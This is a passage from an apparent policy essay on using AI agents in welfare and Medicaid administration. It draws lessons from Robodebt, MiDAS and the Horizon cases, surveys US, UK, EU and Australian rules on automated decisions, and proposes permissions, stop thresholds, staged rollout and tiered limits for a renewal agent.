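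Robodebt's arithmetic was simple, and one sentence in each notice could have explained it. An agent's mistake is harder to explain, but a log can show which payslip the agent opened, what income figure it took and what the rules engine calculated. The cleaner could use that record to point out that the agent had read a yearly total as a monthly one. The log would be less useful to an engineer trying to predict which other payslips the agent will misread.

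In Michigan, the people who heard about errors often couldn't act on them. Debra Singleton ran overpayment collection but had no power to stop it. Her staff had to tell callers who asked about appeals to hang up and dial customer service, because agency policy prohibited transfers between toll-free numbers. The unit that handled bankrupt claimants had no procedure for checking whether a fraud finding was valid. Stephen Geskey, who ran the policy unit, testified that he had advised against the automatic fraud rules and that his advice "went unheeded".

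The agency's director had the authority to stop the system, and she switched off the automatic fraud findings in August 2015 after staff alerted her. Much of the knowledge about the problem lay with staff below her who lacked that authority. A log would have recorded the complaints without giving anyone else the power to act on them by stopping the system. If agents replace caseworkers, fewer employees will be able to notice a problem or hold up a case.

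When a tribunal finds a method unlawful, an agent could also identify every other case that used the method and suspend collection until a lawyer has reviewed the ruling, if the agency wrote rules allowing it. This would have helped Robodebt recipients as early as 2017. But DHS already knew about the rulings, and an agency that wants to ignore such rulings won't give an agent permission to act on them.

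**Dividing the blame.** MiDAS involved a state agency and a few contractors. An agent may also depend on a model developer, a cloud company and the firm that connects the model to the agency's records. If the cleaner's agent starts misreading payslips in a week when the developer updated the model, the contractor rewrote the instructions and the agency installed a new scanner, each can plausibly blame the others.

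If the agency has logged the original images, the instructions and the version of the model, investigators can run the same cases again and reverse one change at a time. They would have to repeat each test, because a model may give different answers on different runs. If the agent misreads the payslips in 60 of 100 runs with the new model but in only two with the old one, the update is the likely cause. To make these tests possible, the contract has to give the agency access to the logs and require the developer to keep old versions of the model available.

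Finding the cause of a wrong decision doesn't settle who should pay for it. The Michigan court had contracts, testimony and CSG's written advice, but more than seven years after MiDAS went live, it still left the question of whether FAST and CSG were responsible to a jury.

DSS misled the Ombudsman about the legal advice on Robodebt and about whether the scheme had changed. A log of the software's calculations would not have exposed either deception. It would have shown that DHS was averaging people's incomes, which the Ombudsman already knew.

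The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended, among other measures, a legal duty on agency heads and staff to help the Ombudsman's investigations, and a log of every communication between the Ombudsman and the agency. The government had adopted both by February 2026, according to information the National Anti-Corruption Commission received.

Direct access to case records would also help. The Ombudsman's 2017 report concluded that the debts were accurate "based on the available information". If his staff had picked 200 debts and obtained the payslips from employers, they would have seen that the available information was the problem. Such checks don't require AI, though agents might make them larger and cheaper. But an agency could equally use an agent to produce long, plausible answers to an overseer's questions.

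### When courts presume that the computer was right

Logs are computer records, which courts can trust too much. In England and Wales, courts presume that a computer was working properly unless someone produces evidence that it wasn't. Anyone relying on computer evidence in a criminal trial once had to show that the computer had been working properly, but Parliament repealed that rule in 1999.

The UK's Post Office prosecuted hundreds of people who ran its branches because its Horizon accounting software, made by Fujitsu, showed money missing. Courts presumed that the computer was working correctly, so defendants who blamed the software had to produce evidence of faults in a system they couldn't inspect. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice began asking for evidence on how to change this presumption in criminal cases.

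The same problem could arise with an agent's log. If the log records that the agent sent the cleaner a letter on 3 March, an appeal judge may believe it over her. But the entry may show only that the agent requested the letter from another program, which may have failed to send it. An agency that relies on a log against someone should have to show that the log is reliable and disclose any known faults. Otherwise, a more convincing log will be harder for her to prove wrong.

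### Was Robodebt a failure of people and law?

Supporters of agents can reply that Robodebt tells us little about technology, since anyone can divide a salary by 26 on paper. Paul Henman, an academic whose work Carney cites, has argued that Robodebt was "not a techno-failure". Carney thinks it is a stretch to call it automated decision-making, because it mostly removed human investigation from an existing process. None of the causes the NACC identified was a software fault. In an early pilot, DHS staff carried out the process by hand, and they too relied on the tax data when people didn't reply.

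This reply is right about how the scheme began. Officials chose an unlawful method, some of them concealed it, and better software would not have made it legal. DHS could have found out what people had earned each fortnight without an AI agent, by asking their employers as it used to, but that would have cost more.

The reply is much weaker as an explanation of why the scheme harmed so many people. The Royal Commission found that cutting staff out of the process was critical to the savings the government expected. Compliance officers had been handling about 20,000 files a year, and the software sent that many notices in a week. Removing the officers also removed the main safeguard, because they had spoken to recipients and could see when an average made no sense.

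There were technical faults too. The online system sometimes deleted income that people had declared, and it counted some earnings twice when it failed to match employers' names. DHS launched it without properly evaluating the pilots or testing the screens on recipients. These faults probably matter less than income averaging, but blaming only people and law overlooks them.

Blaming people and law also gives little reassurance about agents, because the same kinds of officials would be in charge of them, under similar pressure to save money. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* says the Royal Commission expected that more sophisticated AI could do even greater harm, because of its speed and scale and because its failures would be harder to trace to their source. The Commission also thought AI could improve government services if agencies used it well.

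Carney tests the reforms by imagining a future scheme that is legal but otherwise has Robodebt's faults, or one that relies on machine learning or a language model. He doubts that either would have ended under the old system without a change of government. He thinks the reforms have restored adequate ways to correct individual errors but do too little about errors that affect many people at once. Australia plans a law on automated decisions, but when Carney wrote, a government could still keep the workings of such a scheme secret.

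If an AI agent checked 800,000 cases by reading payslips, as the law requires, and wrongly found a debt in 5% of them, it would create 40,000 false debts, but a court would have no unlawful formula to strike down. Each person would have to appeal separately, and the agency could correct each case without ever looking for the others.

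## What legal rules and technical limits can do

Laws can require an agency to warn people before it stops their payments, or to leave the decision to an official. Technical limits can block an action whatever the agent concludes. Legislators wrote most of the laws in force in December 2026 for final decisions, so several barely apply to an agent that only recommends a decision. Technical limits can cover some of what these laws miss, but an old system may not support them.

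### American rules on notice and on who decides

The US Constitution requires due process before a state takes someone's property. In Goldberg v. Kelly (1970), the Supreme Court ruled that a state must offer a hearing before it stops welfare payments. Six years later, in Mathews v. Eldridge, the Court let the government stop disability benefits first and hold the full hearing afterwards. The protection therefore varies between programmes. An AI agent's recommendation does not itself deprive anyone of property, so due process covers only the decision that follows.

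Medicaid's rules are more specific. A state must first try to renew someone's coverage using data it can already get, as HFMA explains. If it can't, it should send a prefilled form and allow at least 30 days for a reply. It must give 10 days' notice and the right to a hearing before it takes adverse action. Someone who asks for a hearing before the cut-off date generally keeps their coverage until the decision, although the state may try to recover the cost if they lose.

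Other rules limit who may decide. The federal regulation *Single State agency*, published in the eCFR, lets a state's Medicaid agency delegate eligibility decisions only to a government agency that hires its staff on merit, not to a contractor. The regulation doesn't mention software, and states already renew coverage automatically, so it probably doesn't stop the Medicaid agency from using an AI agent under its own authority. It also reserves policymaking for the agency's own officials, and a vendor that instructs an AI agent to treat an unreadable payslip as missing is arguably making policy.

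SNAP is stricter. Federal law requires that staff hired on merit interview applicants, determine eligibility and make changes that may affect someone's benefits, according to the Food and Nutrition Service, the USDA agency that oversees the programme. *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025), the service's memo to states, explains how this applies to software. States only have to notify the service about some kinds of chatbots and fixed-rule bots, but they need its approval before they use AI. The approval requirement includes software that only flags records for extra review, so it also covers an agent that only makes recommendations. The state also has to explain how it would audit the technology's individual actions if someone appealed.

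The memo lists bots that states already use. Georgia's bot fills in some renewal applications and flags mismatches, and a worker then certifies the case. Illinois's bot processes a household's periodic report by itself if nothing has changed. In Texas, a bot compares one-person households with official death records and, after a perfect match, sends a notice that benefits will stop. So software can already start an adverse action in SNAP, apparently before any official looks at the case.

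The memo is guidance and doesn't have the force of law. The staffing rule may also be loosened. In May 2026, the Food and Nutrition Service's *Merit Personnel and Waivers* (2026) told states that the rule was under review and invited them to propose trials in which other staff, such as contractors, certify cases. The service had earlier seen "systemic failures" when states used such staff for parts of this work. The trials don't concern software, but if a contractor's AI agent recommended a decision and a contractor's employee approved it, no public official would have looked at the case.

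### A federal memo that covers recommendations

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets rules for how federal agencies use AI. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025) places extra requirements on "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects people's rights, safety or access to services. AI can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision, so an agent that only recommends decisions isn't exempt just because an official signs them.

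OMB presumes that AI is high-impact if it serves as a principal basis for deciding whether someone stays eligible for a benefit, detecting fraud in government services, or imposing a benefit penalty. An agency that disagrees has to explain why in writing. Agencies had until April 2026 to put the required safeguards in place, including testing, an impact assessment, ongoing monitoring, and timely human review for people the AI affects. They have to stop using high-impact AI that doesn't comply.

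The memo has large gaps:

- It binds only federal agencies, so it doesn't reach the state offices that decide most Medicaid and SNAP cases.
- It excludes software that follows only human-written rules. An American Robodebt would fall outside it.
- Small, short pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. The IRS's pilot of an agent that builds fraud cases might qualify.
- The chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would seriously impede critical operations, though the agency generally has to publish a summary of the reasons.
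- It gives the public no new rights, so a taxpayer can't sue under it because the IRS skipped a test.

### When is a person "meaningfully" involved?

Britain's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the country's rules on automated decisions, and the new rules took full effect on 5 February 2026. They apply when a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect and is made without "meaningful human involvement". The agency then has to tell the person about the decision, let her respond to and contest it, and have a human intervene if she wants. The rules do not expressly require the agency to do any of this before it stops a payment.

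These safeguards don't cover an agent that only recommends if an official is meaningfully involved in the decision. The Act doesn't fully define meaningful involvement, but it requires agencies to consider how far the decision relies on profiling, and ministers can add detail by regulation. In June, Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, was still consulting on its draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). The ICO (2026) also reported evidence that organisations apply the term inconsistently. It is unclear, for example, whether an official who spends 72 seconds on each renewal is meaningfully involved.

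HMRC's staff made every Child Benefit suspension by hand in 2025. If HMRC did the same today, it could argue that the safeguards don't apply, and families would have to show that working through a list of matches isn't meaningful human involvement. Other duties might still help them. *Humans in the lead* (2026), from LOTI, London's office for public-sector technology, notes that many automated decisions outside these rules are still subject to human-review and transparency duties under other law.

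Public Law Project's *written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* objected that the change removes people's right not to have computers alone make significant decisions about them, except where the decision uses sensitive data, such as health information. A fully automated decision that uses such data generally needs either explicit consent or both a legal basis and a substantial public interest. Someone claiming a disability benefit therefore has more protection than someone claiming help with rent.

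### Rules on the way in Europe and Australia

The EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk if public authorities use it to evaluate whether people qualify for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. "Evaluate" is broad enough to include an agent that recommends a decision. The Act exempts AI that does narrow or preparatory tasks and doesn't materially influence the decision, unless it profiles people. An agent that only sorts the cleaner's documents might be exempt, but one that proposed closing her case would be high-risk.

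These rules aren't in force yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules will generally cover AI already in use by that date only if its design later changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A benefits office that launched an agent in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years without meeting the new requirements, as long as it didn't change the design significantly.

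The EU's data protection law restricts decisions that software makes alone. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. By the same reasoning, a court might treat an agent's recommendation as the decision if officials nearly always follow it.

According to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023), Australia's government accepted all 56 of the Robodebt inquiry's recommendations, some only in principle. It committed to a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reported that the inquiry called for a clear route to review, plain explanations on departments' websites, published rules and algorithms that independent experts could examine, and a body to audit the systems. The general law was still only planned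 in 2026, according to Carney.

Australia's Parliament passed a narrower duty in 2024, which is due to start on 10 December 2026. Agencies will have to describe in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions that computer programs make or substantially contribute to. The duty should cover many agents that only make recommendations, but a claimant won't learn from a general description why her own payment stopped.

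The British Act would cover a fixed-rule system like MiDAS but might not cover an agent that only makes recommendations. OMB's memo covers many agents of that kind but would not cover MiDAS.

| Rule | Covers fixed-rule software? | Covers an agent that only recommends? |
|---|---|---|
| US due process | Yes | No, only the decision that follows |
| Medicaid's limits on who decides | Doesn't mention software | No |
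| SNAP automation memo | Yes | Yes, the state needs approval first |
| OMB memo, for federal agencies | No | Yes, if its output is a principal basis for the decision |
| British Act | Yes | Only if no official is meaningfully involved |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Generally no | Yes, unless its work is only preparatory |
| Australian privacy duty, from 10 December 2026 | Yes | Often, but it requires only a general description |

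### Approval at launch and supervision afterwards

Even a good rule needs someone to apply it after an agent starts work. In *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six German officials from three federal, two state and one municipal agency about how their agencies oversee digital projects.

Separate units for data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility often had the power to veto a project. Project teams went to them at specific points, such as when starting a project, using a new kind of data or moving from a prototype to wider use. Oversight mostly ended once a unit gave approval. The relationship was often adversarial, and some teams reduced a project's scope before showing it to these units. Only one official knew of a body in their organisation with formal authority specifically over AI.

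This arrangement is a poor fit for agents. Suppose a developer updates a model and the agent starts misreading one employer's payslips. The agency has no new project and no new data, so nobody asks for another approval. Something similar happened when HMRC moved its payroll check after the pilot.

Schmitz and colleagues recommend moving daily supervision into the departments that use the agents, while keeping some central oversight. But the officials described overloaded staff who saw new technical duties as a burden, so a department would need to free up time for this work. Schmitz and colleagues also recommend that public servants help design the screens they will use, and that technical teams and subject experts have separate tools. A caseworker, for example, needs to see which payslip an agent relied on rather than a graph of its response times.

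For legacy systems, the study advises against assuming that oversight software can monitor the whole process. Some steps may happen on paper or in a system that keeps no usable log, and a person has to take over when automatic checks can't cover them. An agency could apply this by listing the steps it can't monitor automatically and preventing the AI agent from acting alone on cases that involve them.

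Six interviews can't show how common these problems are, even in Germany. The researchers recruited all six officials through a course on AI in the public sector that one of the team coordinated. The interviews covered oversight of existing digital projects, so the conclusion that agents will make the problems worse is partly an inference. The study also leaves out the private companies that supply much of the technology.

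### Seven limits and the failures they answer

Technical limits work best when the agent can't change them. The table pairs seven limits with the failures they could have prevented or reduced.

| Limit | Failure it answers | What an old system may lack |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | MiDAS could make a fraud finding and begin collecting the money | Separate permissions to read, change and close a case |
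| A record from which staff can reconstruct a decision | Michigan couldn't recreate some decisions from its old system | Earlier values, if updates overwrite them |
| Notice before payment stops | HMRC suspended payments first and asked questions afterwards | A status that keeps a case open while someone replies |
| Staged rollout | HMRC expanded before it knew how most early cases would end | A way to send only some cases to the new process |
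| Automatic stop thresholds | MiDAS kept making automatic fraud findings for 22 months | Up-to-date counts of outcomes |
| Tested reversal | A correction in one system can leave a false debt in another | A list of every system that received the data |
| A named owner with power to halt | Michigan's head of overpayment collection couldn't stop collections | Staff who know how to stop a batch safely |

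**Permissions.** An old system may offer only one kind of caseworker login, which can open, change and close any case. An agent that uses it gets all those powers. To limit them, the agency can put a small program, called a gateway, between the agent and the old system that passes on only approved commands. If closing a case isn't one of them, the agent might still misread the cleaner's payslip but couldn't close her case itself.

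The gateway doesn't control what the overnight batch does with a permitted command, so staff have to run each command through a full batch cycle in a test copy of the system before treating it as safe.

In a staged rollout, an agency should expand only when it knows how the previous stage's cases ended. A rule that required final outcomes in 95% of cases before each expansion would have stopped HMRC by mid-September 2025. Such a rule would also slow the rollout. The reply and notice periods alone can take 40 days in a Medicaid renewal, so stages of 500, 5,000 and 50,000 cases could easily take half a year.

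**Stop thresholds.** Suppose an agent normally proposes closing 10% of cases. In a batch of 1,000, it will propose about 100 closures, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 9.5. Chance alone will rarely produce more than 128 closures, about three standard deviations above the average, so the agency sets the gateway to stop the agent when it proposes a 129th.

If a new fault makes the agent propose closing another 5% of cases, the expected number rises to 150, and the first batch has about a 97% chance of triggering the stop. A fault that adds only 1% of cases will usually not trigger it. Over 50 batches, though, that fault will add about 500 closures to the usual 5,000, an increase unlikely to be chance because the standard deviation is 67. The agency therefore needs a limit on each batch to catch large faults and a monthly limit to catch small ones. Real closure rates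 also change with the seasons and local layoffs, so the agency should base both limits on its own past closure rates.

Neither limit would detect an error the agent carried over from the old system, such as the Medicaid household error, because the closure rate would look normal. To find it, staff would have to check the decisions themselves, for example by using the original documents to redo a random sample.

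**Power to halt.** *Rethinking the Loop* (2025), from the American digital rights group CDT, argues that whoever oversees a benefits system needs actual power to change, suspend or end its use. That person also has to know what happens to cases when the agent stops. The *Medicaid Renewals Playbook*, from USDS, the federal unit Farrell worked for, describes scheduled programs that find people whose eligibility ends soon, apply the rules and record the results. If the owner halts the agent but another program closes every case past its end date, the halt will cause people to lose coverage. The stop command should therefore also extend those dates. Federal rules support this, because a state has to keep covering people until it finds them ineligible.

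### A Medicaid renewal agent at five levels

Most adults who gained Medicaid through its expansion will have to renew every six months instead of once a year, starting with renewals due on or after 1 January 2027, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Rural Health's *CMS Issues Guidance on Medicaid Eligibility Redeterminations*. A state might use an agent to handle the extra work. The table shows one way to limit what the agent can do.

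| Level | What the agent may do alone | What needs an official | What stops the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read | Collect wages, letters and past renewals | Access to a new kind of record | A test search misses a document that staff know exists |
| 2. Draft | Fill in the renewal form and summarise the case | Approval of new letter templates | Staff find wrong incomes in more than 1% of sampled drafts |
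| 3. Recommend | Propose renewal, a question or closure | The decision on every proposed closure | Proposed closures exceed the batch or monthly limit |
| 4. Take a reversible action | Renew people whose data confirm they qualify, send standard forms, extend an end date | Renewals where the evidence conflicts | Too many sampled renewals are wrong, or returned mail rises sharply |
| 5. Take an action that is hard to reverse | Nothing | Ending or reducing coverage, or seeking repayment | The agent attempts any of these |

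Suppose the cleaner and her son have Medicaid coverage until 30 June. In mid-April, the agent reads the quarterly wage file, which still includes the job she lost. Her son qualifies even at that income, so the agent renews his coverage without waiting for his mother's result.

The cleaner's own income appears too high. If the agent finds her former employer's letter, the evidence conflicts, so the agent sends both documents to an official, who can call the employer and renew her coverage. If it finds no letter, it sends her a form and waits 30 days. If she doesn't reply, it checks for returned mail and other addresses before proposing to end her coverage. An official then reads the file and tries to reach her another way. If the official still decides to end her coverage, she gets at least 10 days' notice and can ask for a hearing.

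Requiring an official to review every closure may be practical. Suppose a state has 50,000 renewals a month. An AI agent confirms 35,000 from existing data, and another 9,000 people return forms that resolve their cases. Reviewing the remaining 6,000 possible closures for 20 minutes each would take 2,000 hours, the same as spending 2.4 minutes on every renewal.

CHAI (2026), a coalition that publishes guides to AI in health care, recommends keeping human oversight for complex or borderline renewals. Such oversight isn't enough by itself, because a case with a missing letter can look simple. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Offers Guides for Responsible AI Use in Medicaid Eligibility* reports that CHAI's guides also call for a ban on fully automated denials and disenrolment, which would protect the cleaner.

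### Should software be allowed to approve but not refuse?

The renewal agent follows the rule that software may grant a benefit but only an official may deny it. MACPAC, which advises Congress on Medicaid, has proposed a related rule for decisions about whether Medicaid will pay for a treatment, not whether a person qualifies for coverage. Its *Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization* (2026) recommends that federal guidance state that "adverse determinations may not be made by automation tools alone". It also treats approving less care than someone requested as a decision that needs a qualified person. A benefits rule should do the same, since software could otherwise "approve" $100 for someone who is entitled to $300.

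The rule makes sense because a wrong refusal can immediately leave someone without food or medicine, while a wrong approval mostly costs the government money. But that cost can be large. Suppose the agent wrongly renews 2% of its 35,000 automatic cases, and staff would have wrongly renewed 1%. The 350 extra wrong renewals, at $500 a month for six months, would cost $1.05 million. The agent would save about 11,700 staff hours, worth $467,000 at $40 an hour. On these figures the state loses money, so it still has to test approvals carefully.

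CBPP's *Congressional Delay of SNAP Cost Shift Urgently Needed to Protect Food Assistance* explains that overpayments count towards the error rate that will set a state's share of the SNAP benefit bill. A few wrong approvals could therefore cost a state much more than the overpayments themselves. If a state distributes $2 billion a year and has an error rate of 5.8%, another $8 million in overpayments would raise the rate to 6.2%, above the 6% threshold, and could leave the state with a bill of $100 million. A state in that position has a strong reason to make its software approve fewer people.

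The claimant may also have to pay for an agent's mistake, because SNAP rules generally require states to collect overpayments even when the agency caused them. If an agent misreads the cleaner's payslip and overpays her by $150 a month for a year, she could owe $1,800 even though she told the truth. To protect her, the agency would have to bear the cost of wrong approvals when the claimant gave accurate information. In SNAP, this would probably require a change in federal rules. The agency could still end future payments after proper notice.

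Under this rule, delay can act as a hidden refusal. If software approves 80% of applicants in a day and the rest wait three months, the people waiting have no money and no official denial to appeal. OMB lists AI that "silently declines to take an action" among the ways AI's risks can be hard to see. People with irregular earnings would probably wait most often, because their cases are harder to confirm from data. The agency needs a deadline for these cases, and people renewing should keep their benefits while they wait.

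The rule also works badly for some licences. Massachusetts left a driver's licence in force when it should have withdrawn it, and such a wrong approval can endanger other people. A licensing agency could let software renew a routine shop permit but require an official's review or a complete check of other states' records before renewing a commercial driver's licence.

### What an old system can support

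An old system can usually support an agent that reads and drafts, because the agency can let the agent work from a copy of the records instead of the live system. The copy needs a visible date, since it may be a day or more behind. The agent can also make recommendations if the official can open the original documents and the agency stores its own snapshot of what the agent read.

Level 4 is harder. A gateway can restrict commands and keep a log even if the old system can't, and it can stop sending new actions when a threshold is reached. But it can't recall a notice that a batch job has already printed, so the agent shouldn't make an update on its own if staff don't know where that update goes. The agency may need to repair one part of the system first, for instance by adding a status that holds a renewal open.

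### What the three views might accept

Code for America could accept nearly all of these limits, since it wants AI to prepare cases for staff. Ilves and colleagues would probably accept them at an early stage but object to making them permanent, because they want agents to decide routine claims. They could reasonably ask an agency what results would justify giving an agent more authority, and an agency that can't answer is treating its pilot limits as permanent.

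Legal advocates would probably accept software that finds eligible people or renews their coverage. NHeLP's *Principles for Fairer, More Responsive Automated Decision Systems* (2023) praises states that used SNAP data to find adults who might qualify for Medicaid and sent them a shorter form, which helped enrol hundreds of thousands of people. It also warns that automated systems can hide the criteria behind a decision. Advocates would therefore want the notice, the record and a real right to contest the outcome, and would have good reason to insist on protection from later debts.

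Pahlka and the Niskanen writers would probably like the named owner and the small stages, since both require someone in the agency to understand the system. They would be more wary of approval rules that add months of paperwork without improving the software. They would also want the agency, not the vendor, to control the gateway and its logs, because otherwise the official with the power to halt the agent might have to file a change request to do so.
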